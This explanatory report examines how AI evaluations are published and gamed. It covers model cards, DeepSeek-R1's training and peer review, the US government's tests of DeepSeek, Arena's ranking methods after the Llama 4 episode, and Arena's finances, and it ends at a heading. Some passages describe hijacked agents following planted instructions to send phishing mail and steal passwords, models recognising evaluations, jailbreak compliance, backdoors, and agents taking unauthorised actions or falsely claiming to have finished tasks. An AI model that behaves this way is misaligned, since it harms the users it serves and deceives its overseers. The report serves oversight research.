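Scores also depend on the test settings. On the word-prediction test LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no worked examples in the prompt, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can therefore result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model.

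A developer may also run a test many times, or on several versions of a model, and publish only one result. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) compares two versions of the model. For AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, it lists a violation rate of 30% for one version and a dash for the other. Readers cannot tell whether xAI skipped that test or left out the result.

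Readers also cannot be sure that the developer tested the model it released. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company ran its tests on a "near-final" version. The last changes may have been trivial, but Fortune reported a warning that further training can greatly change a model's behavior. Developers also publish some model cards late or not at all.

Models that recognise a test complicate the matter further. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that Claude 4 clearly knew in some cases that Anthropic was evaluating it. Anthropic had measured how common this was in only one of its evaluations, by counting the times the model mentioned it unprompted, so the count would have missed any cases where the model recognised the test without saying so.

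Other weaknesses become apparent only after publication. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected its May card's figures for a coding test, four weeks after publishing the right ones in another document. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist.

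### The Evaluation Cards proposal

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make some of these gaps visible by combining published test results with information about the tests and the models. For each result, the system shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other scores are comparable. It also traces a headline number to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on one version of that test, as reported by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis.

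The group applied the system to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same test, the developers had filled in none of the required settings, while the outside groups had filled in 16.6%. Some of these gaps may come from the databases the system draws on, since the original documents may contain details that nobody has entered.

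Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the group's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Such differences can come from different settings rather than mistakes, but readers can't tell which without knowing the settings.

Evaluation Cards cannot recover private test questions or results that a developer never published. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and decisions made before a test to other systems, such as preregistration, in which testers record their plans in advance. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts of GPT-4's programming performance before training ended, and it hoped the practice would spread. With a public register of planned tests, outsiders could notice when a developer never reported a result.

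## How DeepSeek-R1 was published

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a report on how it had trained the model, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's weights and most details of its training. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Within about a week, R1 shared first place on Arena in a ranking that adjusts for writing style. The US stock market fell sharply after the release.

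### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and of R1-Zero, an experimental version it had trained first. It released both under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. R1 has 671 billion weights, so few university groups could afford the hardware to run it. DeepSeek therefore added six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It made them by distillation, training existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

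DeepSeek kept the training data and the full training code private, so R1 is an open-weight model but does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. DeepSeek also published no substantial safety tests in January.

### How the training method works

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes the training method in detail. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model trained to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, with a separate reward for using the required layout. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning steps.

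The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

If all 16 answers use the right layout and four are correct, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, it gets about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, pointed out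 in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The method therefore needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time.

GRPO also limits how far the model can change in one step. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the rewards. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and computing power.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on thousands of more readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on the 800,000 examples, about three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that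 also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Other groups could try the central step without DeepSeek's help. They needed an open base model, problems with known answers, a program to check the model's answers, and enough computing power. They could start with a small model. Copying R1 exactly was much harder because DeepSeek had not released its training examples.

### Attempts to rebuild it

Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to recreate the missing data and training code. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who also reviewed the Nature paper, said that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without examples from those models. A successful replication shows only that the method can work, so DeepSeek could still have used other data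 as well.

Huan Sun of Ohio State University and her colleagues tested R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data. R1 offered one of the best balances of ability and cost, though it was not the most accurate model. Sun said almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. By September, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other model of its kind there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

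### What peer review added

Nature published a revised paper on R1 on 17 September 2025. It was probably the first paper about a major language model to pass peer review, in which independent experts assess the work before a journal accepts it. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

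DeepSeek warns in the revised paper that R1's lifelike reasoning style mainly reflects the company's design choices. Human annotators had rewritten some of the early examples in a conversational style, and R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's does. Kambhampati still doubted that the written reasoning shows how the model reaches an answer. The training rewards everything in a correct response, including dead ends, so a right answer does not mean that the steps before it were sound.

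DeepSeek also disclosed the cost of training R1 for the first time. Training used 147,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Readers can check the arithmetic for R1-Zero, which ran on 512 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours, but they cannot check DeepSeek's records of those hours. The total leaves out V3-Base, which cost about $6 million, and earlier experiments on a smaller model. Building R1 from nothing would therefore have cost over twenty times the $294,000 reported in headlines.

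The paper now gives the number of problems of each kind in the data, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science. It also explains how DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the training data by deleting texts that shared a sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admits that the filter could miss paraphrased questions, so scores on tests published before 2024 may be too high. DeepSeek also tested the model on newer questions.

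In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher objected that the main article described the training data only as coming from the internet. The researcher said that even the 83-page supplement left out where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it and whether it raised copyright problems. The supplement does name two programming-contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, as sources for more than 7,600 problems, but it doesn't name specific sources for most of the data.

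DeepSeek's descriptions of its data are also hard to reconcile. The paper says that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a more general statement by the company that it also obtains proprietary datasets under signed agreements. Both could be true if the licensed data were e-books or were used to train other models, but outsiders cannot tell whether either was the case.

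In its exchanges with the reviewers, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text, and the paper says that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Sun found the denial as convincing as anything a publication could offer, while Tunstall said he could not be 100% sure it was true.

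### The safety results and the US government's tests

For the revised paper, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 safety questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination, crime and privacy. An OpenAI model judged the answers, and in a sample its judgements matched people's more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek tested its own models with and without a separate filter. The filter checks users' questions for risky keywords, and V3 then reviews the conversations it flags.

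| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

The filter greatly reduced unsafe answers, largely by refusing more often. It runs on DeepSeek's service, so someone who downloads the weights gets the unfiltered model in the first row. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3 for these reviews and advised other companies to build a similar filter.

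The critic of the Nature paper also objected that DeepSeek had relied on fixed tests, whereas real attackers adapt. DeepSeek did test R1 against jailbreaks, but it used an extended version of the same question set.

Less than two weeks after the Nature paper, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, published its own tests. CAISI compared R1, a May update called R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

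NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in these tests.

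The best American model also solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, one American model performed similarly to V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI was not a neutral evaluator. A White House plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, but they can download the same DeepSeek models and try known jailbreaks, so a large error in the jailbreak results would be easy to expose.

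### Peer review and fast replacement

The Nature paper appeared eight months after R1's release. By then DeepSeek had also released R1-0528 and V3.1, and users had downloaded R1 millions of times. By May 2026, *Frontier Lag*, a paper on academic AI evaluation, had cited a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Journal review is therefore too slow to help anyone decide whether to release a model, and the safety findings in a reviewed paper may not apply to the version people are using.

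Peer review is better suited to claims about methods than to claims about a particular model, because later models can use the same method. Reviewers can also ask for information that a company would otherwise leave out, as they did with R1. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, argued that it becomes very hard to judge the risks of these systems if developers don't share much of how they build them. The delay for review did less harm with R1 than it would with a closed model, because anyone could test R1's weights in the meantime. With a model available only through an API, the developer might have withdrawn the version under review before the paper came out.

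Sun urged other companies to follow DeepSeek's example, but no later frontier model appears to have gone through a similar review.

### What researchers need weights for

Outsiders can learn a great deal about a model without its weights. CAISI tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both closed models, and anyone with API access can look for jailbreaks or measure how often a model gives wrong answers.

When a model is available only through an API, its developer decides who gets access. DeepSeek had trouble using OpenAI's o1 from mainland China, so its comparison relied on the scores OpenAI had published. Testers using an API also may not be able to tell which part of a system prevents harm, whereas someone with the weights can test the model alone. DeepSeek could measure R1 with and without its filter, but it had only the combined result for the American models.

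Other research requires access to a model's internal workings. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one, Oozeer and colleagues studied models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They found a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a model with half a billion weights and translated it for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. The translated vector cut the backdoor's success rate in the larger models from almost every time to less than 5%.

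Lee and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2. A vector from the 774-million-weight version reduced toxic language by 20–25% in both that version and the full model. Each study cost less than $80 in computing time. The researchers could not have done either study through an ordinary API, because it returns only the model's output.

Open weights are necessary for some kinds of scrutiny but not all. Even with R1's weights, researchers cannot search its training data or confirm what DeepSeek spent.

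### The proposal for small "analog" models

In October 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian proposed a compromise in which governments would let laboratories keep their frontier models closed but require them to publish a small "analog" of each one. Researchers would look for safety methods in the analog, and the laboratory could then apply them to the large model.

The analog would have a similar architecture to the original and 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The developer would train it on the same data, distil the large model into it, and publish its weights under a permissive licence one to three months after the large model's release. The developer would also publish a model card, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory after that, and penalties could include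 fines.

An analog of R1 would have between 3.4 billion and 34 billion weights. Four of DeepSeek's six distilled models are in that range, but they would not qualify because DeepSeek built them on Alibaba's and Meta's models, which were trained on different data. A finding about the distilled models' internal workings may therefore reveal little about R1.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Most of this, $70,053, is for 5,700 processor-hours of initial training. That seems far too low if the analog must learn from all the data used to train the frontier model. V3-Base, for example, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, an 8-billion-weight model that used all its weights for each token would need about 7 × 10^23 operations. An Nvidia H100 processor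 running constantly at its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second would complete only 2 × 10^22 in 5,700 hours. The initial training would then cost more than thirty times the estimate, or over $2 million. This is still only a few per cent of the roughly $90 million budget implied by the 0.1% figure, so the plan could be affordable, though it would cost much more than its proponents suggest.

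The more serious doubt is whether findings from a small model apply to a much larger one. In the backdoor experiment, whose lead researcher also co-wrote the proposal, the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest, but an analog could be 200 times smaller than the original. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave in ways that small ones do not, and that research on transferring safety methods between them is at an early stage.

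The proposal's main precedent is Meta's Llama, whose public weights researchers have used in more than 60 peer-reviewed safety and interpretability studies. This shows demand for models that researchers can open up, but Meta published Llama itself rather than a small stand-in for a closed model. An analog would also do little to help researchers check a developer's claims about a specific frontier model. For instance, testing the small model cannot confirm a system card's claim that the large one rarely deceives users.

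## The Llama 4 ranking on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and published their weights. It advertised Maverick with a high score from the voting site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The score came from a different version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation but did not release. The version people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

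The episode drew attention to how developers used Arena before a launch. A company could test many private variants (unreleased versions of a model under disguised names) and then publish the score of only one. How much a company gains from this depends on how Arena calculates scores.

### How votes become scores

A Chatbot Arena user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Arena does not count votes from its side-by-side mode, where users choose the models and can see their names.

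Arena then works out which set of scores best fits all the votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from the results of pairwise contests. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A's score is 30 points higher than B's. The exponent is then −30/400, or −0.075. Ten to that power is about 0.84, and 1/1.84 is about 0.54, so voters should prefer A in about 54% of battles. A lead of 100 points would raise A's share to 64%, and a lead of 400 points would raise it to 91%.

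These predictions depend on several assumptions. One is unbiased sampling, meaning the votes behind a score must be typical of the votes the model would get in general. Another is transitivity. If A is 30 points ahead of B, and B is 30 points ahead of C, the formula puts A 60 points ahead of C and predicts that A wins 59% of their battles, even if the two have never battled. That prediction can fail if A battled B mostly on programming questions and B battled C mostly on requests for poems. Finally, a chain of battles must connect every model to every other. If a group of old models had battled only each other, their scores could not be compared with those of newer models.

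Voters also respond to presentation. Arena's style control adjusts for differences in length and formatting between the two answers when it calculates the ranking. If model A leads model B by 30 points, and 20 of those points are attributed to longer answers with more headings, A's adjusted lead is 10. However, a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, and the adjustment can't remove the effect of a style that nobody has measured.

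Arena uses the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each of these two biases.

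### The two versions of Maverick

Meta's announcement gave Maverick a score of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had released. Meta told The Verge that this version was optimised for chat and that the company experimented with many variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name included the word "experimental". But Meta had not explained that the downloadable model might score differently.

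Within days, Arena said that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents in the battles, with frequent emoticons. With style control on, it dropped from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain part of its success. The rest may reflect better answers, or features of its style that the adjustment missed.

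By 12 April, Arena had ranked the downloadable version 32nd. The Decoder warned against reading too much into that rank, because neighbouring models often had very close scores and some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis calculates from seven standard tests, Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3, which scored 53. Maverick did much worse on questions about long stories. With texts of 120,000 tokens, it answered 28.1% correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly.

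Fixed tests also depend on scoring choices. Artificial Analysis at first marked some correct multiple-choice answers as wrong because of their wording. Once it accepted answers such as "The best answer is A", Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to online services still adjusting their set-ups. That could explain why the downloadable model worked better on some services than others, but not the difference between the two Arena rankings, since Meta had acknowledged using another version on Arena.

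Arena could check Meta's advertising quickly because the weights were public. It downloaded the release version from Hugging Face and put it through the same battles. If Meta had offered Maverick only through an API, Arena would have had to trust the company to give it the same model that customers got.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues released *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Arena that covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The NeurIPS conference published the paper later in 2025. Arena's operators, by then called LMArena, disputed many of the study's findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

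Singh and colleagues examined a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and traced 27 private variants to Meta, which had tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4. They traced ten to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate ranking for models that read images.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that developers were already testing several versions of a model at once before Llama 4. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Since nobody develops a new frontier model in a week, the paper infers that Google had been testing several versions at the same time. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the pattern that the paper's later analysis of Chatbot Arena battles found.

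LMArena answered that any developer could submit as many private variants as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues reported that Cohere had never submitted a private variant before their study, and that the four they counted for Cohere came from their own experiments. Cohere's total shows that a smaller company could get access once it asked, but it is weak evidence about companies that didn't know they could ask.

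Singh and colleagues wrote that no official policy stated that developers could test several variants. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the research group that originally ran the site, describe adding a model under an anonymous label, collecting votes, sharing the rating privately with the developer and then removing the model. They did not spell out that a company could test many versions and choose among them. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included that sentence.

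Each battle gives a developer a real user's prompt and, often, a vote. The paper estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. This was partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Developers that served a model through their own API also saw every prompt sent to it, while other developers could request only a fifth of the data about their models. Testing more variants also brought in more prompts.

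LMArena said that it showed the best models more often, whichever company had made them, to give users a better experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because this left out open-weight models such as Llama. It put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' slides imply a similar share of 38.6%, since they give proprietary models 61.4% of the data. Much of the disagreement over the figures was about whether an open-weight model counts as open source.

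To test whether Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On the ArenaHard test, the 70% version won up to 112% more often than the version with none, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result was not a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its results closely track Arena's. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how many points a company would gain in the public ranking.

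Arena had officially retired 47 models, but the study found another 205 that it had almost entirely stopped showing without announcing it. Open models were more likely to be removed this way. These removals can distort the ranking because users' prompts change over time, and the score of a model removed early reflects only older prompts. If too few of the remaining models were ever compared with it, there is also little evidence of how it ranks against them. LMArena agreed to mark retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list of them. It also adjusts its calculation for differences in how often models appear, but this can't replace the missing comparisons.

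### How much luck can add

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice without telling the site that the two copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise.

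The interval gives an estimate of the advantage. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so an interval of ±21 points means a standard error of about 10.7 points. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the highest measured score will on average be about 2.0 standard errors, or about 21 points, above their true score. In Arena's ranking for the third week of November 2026, 21 extra points would have lifted the seventh model to second place.

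More votes shrink the effect. When two models are about equally good, each vote is close to a coin toss, so the standard error of a model's share of wins after n votes is 0.5/√n. Near an even split, one percentage point of wins equals about seven points of Arena score. The standard error of the score is therefore about 347/√n, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. An interval of ±21 corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes.

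LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The rough formula gives about 14, since the highest of 50 scores is about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so LMArena's estimate is plausible. It is smaller than the 21 points above mainly because it assumes three times as many votes.

The preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* also contained much larger, inconsistent numbers from a simulation. In one passage ten variants add about 100 points to the best score, and in another twenty variants add only about 50, although more variants should add more. LMArena pointed out that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution, and that the result depended on the spread, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65, several times the noise that Arena's intervals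 imply. The abstract that NeurIPS published gives no figure for the simulated gain.

An advantage that comes from luck fades as new people vote, because their votes reflect how good the variant is. If a score starts 21 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 1,000 votes reduce the expected error to about 10 points, and 9,000 more reduce it to about 2. The error is largest at launch, when developers advertise their scores. Arena could also remove the advantage at once by discarding the early votes. In July 2026 it discarded early votes for Claude Fable 5, recalculating the model's scores on four rankings using only votes since the start of that month, but it gave no reason.

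Variants usually also differ in quality, and new votes do not remove a lead that reflects voters' real preferences. If the true scores of the 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured score would be about 45 points above the average, with about 35 points from real differences and 10 from luck. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance, and nine models ranked between them.

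LMArena thinks this kind of choice helps developers find their best model before release. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will choose the model that suits Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of programmers or lawyers. Both views can be right, since a cheerful style with many headings might please a visitor who asks one question but annoy someone who uses the model all day.

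Meta tuned an experimental version of Maverick to appeal to Chatbot Arena voters. Voters liked its style, so it would probably have stayed near the top with more votes. Meta used the experimental version's score to advertise a different model, which misled the public.

### What Arena changed

To limit the effect of luck on scores, LMArena first proposed a policy in 2025 that would mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until LMArena had collected 2,000 votes after the release. In September 2025 it introduced a broader "preliminary" mark for any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release. This mark stays until LMArena has "enough" new votes. The policy doesn't specify how many, but it says a rating needs at least 1,000 votes to stabilise, and typically more.

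Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026 version), has a rule that covers cases like Maverick's. A developer can get a public score shortly before a model's general release if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the one on Arena. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version.

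Arena can enforce this rule most easily for open-weight models, as it showed with Maverick. For closed models, the policy's requirement of at least 30 days' access gives others time to compare the public version with the one on Arena, but small differences would be hard to notice.

The rules still allow a company to test as many variants as the site can handle. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in use in October 2026, does not require the company to disclose how many it tested. A reader who sees a high score for a new model therefore can't tell whether the model was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27, or estimate how much of the score might be luck. Publishing the number of variants next to each preliminary score would solve this without ending private testing. It would also reveal something about a company's plans, which may be one reason developers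 prefer to keep the number private.

LMArena defends private testing partly on the grounds that its users get to try unreleased models and influence how developers build them. This is a real benefit, though users don't know when they vote which company they are helping.

People can also vote dishonestly, for instance to promote a company they favour. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. It also filters out battles in which a model reveals its identity. Outsiders can't measure how much manipulation gets past these checks.

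### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company with investors. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on Arena users' votes and conversations. By June 2026 sales of the service were running at $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use and can stop, so this income is not guaranteed.

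In January 2026, Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualized revenue was $30 million. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported. The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round.

Arena therefore earns money from companies that it also ranks. It has a reason to keep large customers happy, but also a strong reason to keep the ranking honest, because its service would be worth little if nobody trusted its votes. The critics in 2025 accused it of giving large companies better access, not of selling places in the ranking. Arena has published the code for its ranking calculation and some of the votes, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the votes that Arena keeps private.

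The ArenaHard experiment suggests that information about what voters like helps a developer score higher. If it does, a company that buys detailed analyses through the paid service can improve its ranking without anyone breaking a rule. A university group is less likely to be able to afford these analyses.

Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how they behave when users give them longer tasks as agents, such as writing and running a program, on the day it announced its October funding. The index counts three kinds of failure: taking actions the user did not authorise, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*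 (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models notice they are being tested, and that a neutral party needs to examine how models behave in real use. Arena's sessions have an advantage because users bring tasks they want done. But someone has to define each failure and decide when it has occurred, and Arena's other measures of agents show how easy it is to get this wrong.

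One of those measures, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. This gave models more chances to earn credit the more mistakes they made, and no credit if they got everything right the first time. Arena corrected this in September 2026. Two weeks later it replaced a measure of how models recover from command-line errors, which had the same fault and had also counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors. Many models' rankings changed as a result. The initial rankings in the Alignment Index may be just as sensitive to its definitions.

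### The ranking in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that the model had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5.2 came seventh when it entered Arena's general text ranking in the week of 16 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

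| Ranking | Place of Claude Fable 5.2 | Its result | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 7th | 1503 ±9 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st with 1527 ±10 |
| Arena, building web pages | 1st | 1824 ±16 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2nd with 1819 ±11 |
| Arena, agents | 1st | 27.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 2nd with 19.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1st of 74 | 65 | Median of comparable models, 40 |
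| Epoch Capabilities Index, at release | 1st | 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 |

The scores in different rows use different scales and can't be compared, even between Arena's own rankings. Fable 5.2 ranked highest on hard tasks. It led Arena's rankings for web pages and for agents, as well as the index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Fable 5.2 was also closer to the top than seventh place makes it sound. The 24-point gap to Gemini 4 Carbon means voters should prefer the Google model in about 53 battles out of 100. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model in that group, had the same rounded score as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes and its score had a confidence interval of 1494 to 1512, so its exact place could easily change. The gap to first place was larger than this uncertainty, however, so noise probably doesn't explain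 all of it.

The questions people ask on Arena probably account for much of the rest. A voter who wants a recipe or a short explanation may get a good answer from any leading model, and then chooses by tone or length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thought it would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Arena's voters had put Opus 5.5 three points ahead, which is equivalent to winning 50.4% of battles between the two.

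## Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and the laws that followed

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the model entered Arena's ranking in first place by a wide margin. Google published its first safety report on the model three weeks later. In July, Elon Musk's company xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report. Both companies had promised governments that they would publish such information, but the promises set no deadline. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made parts of those promises legal requirements.

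### What the companies had promised

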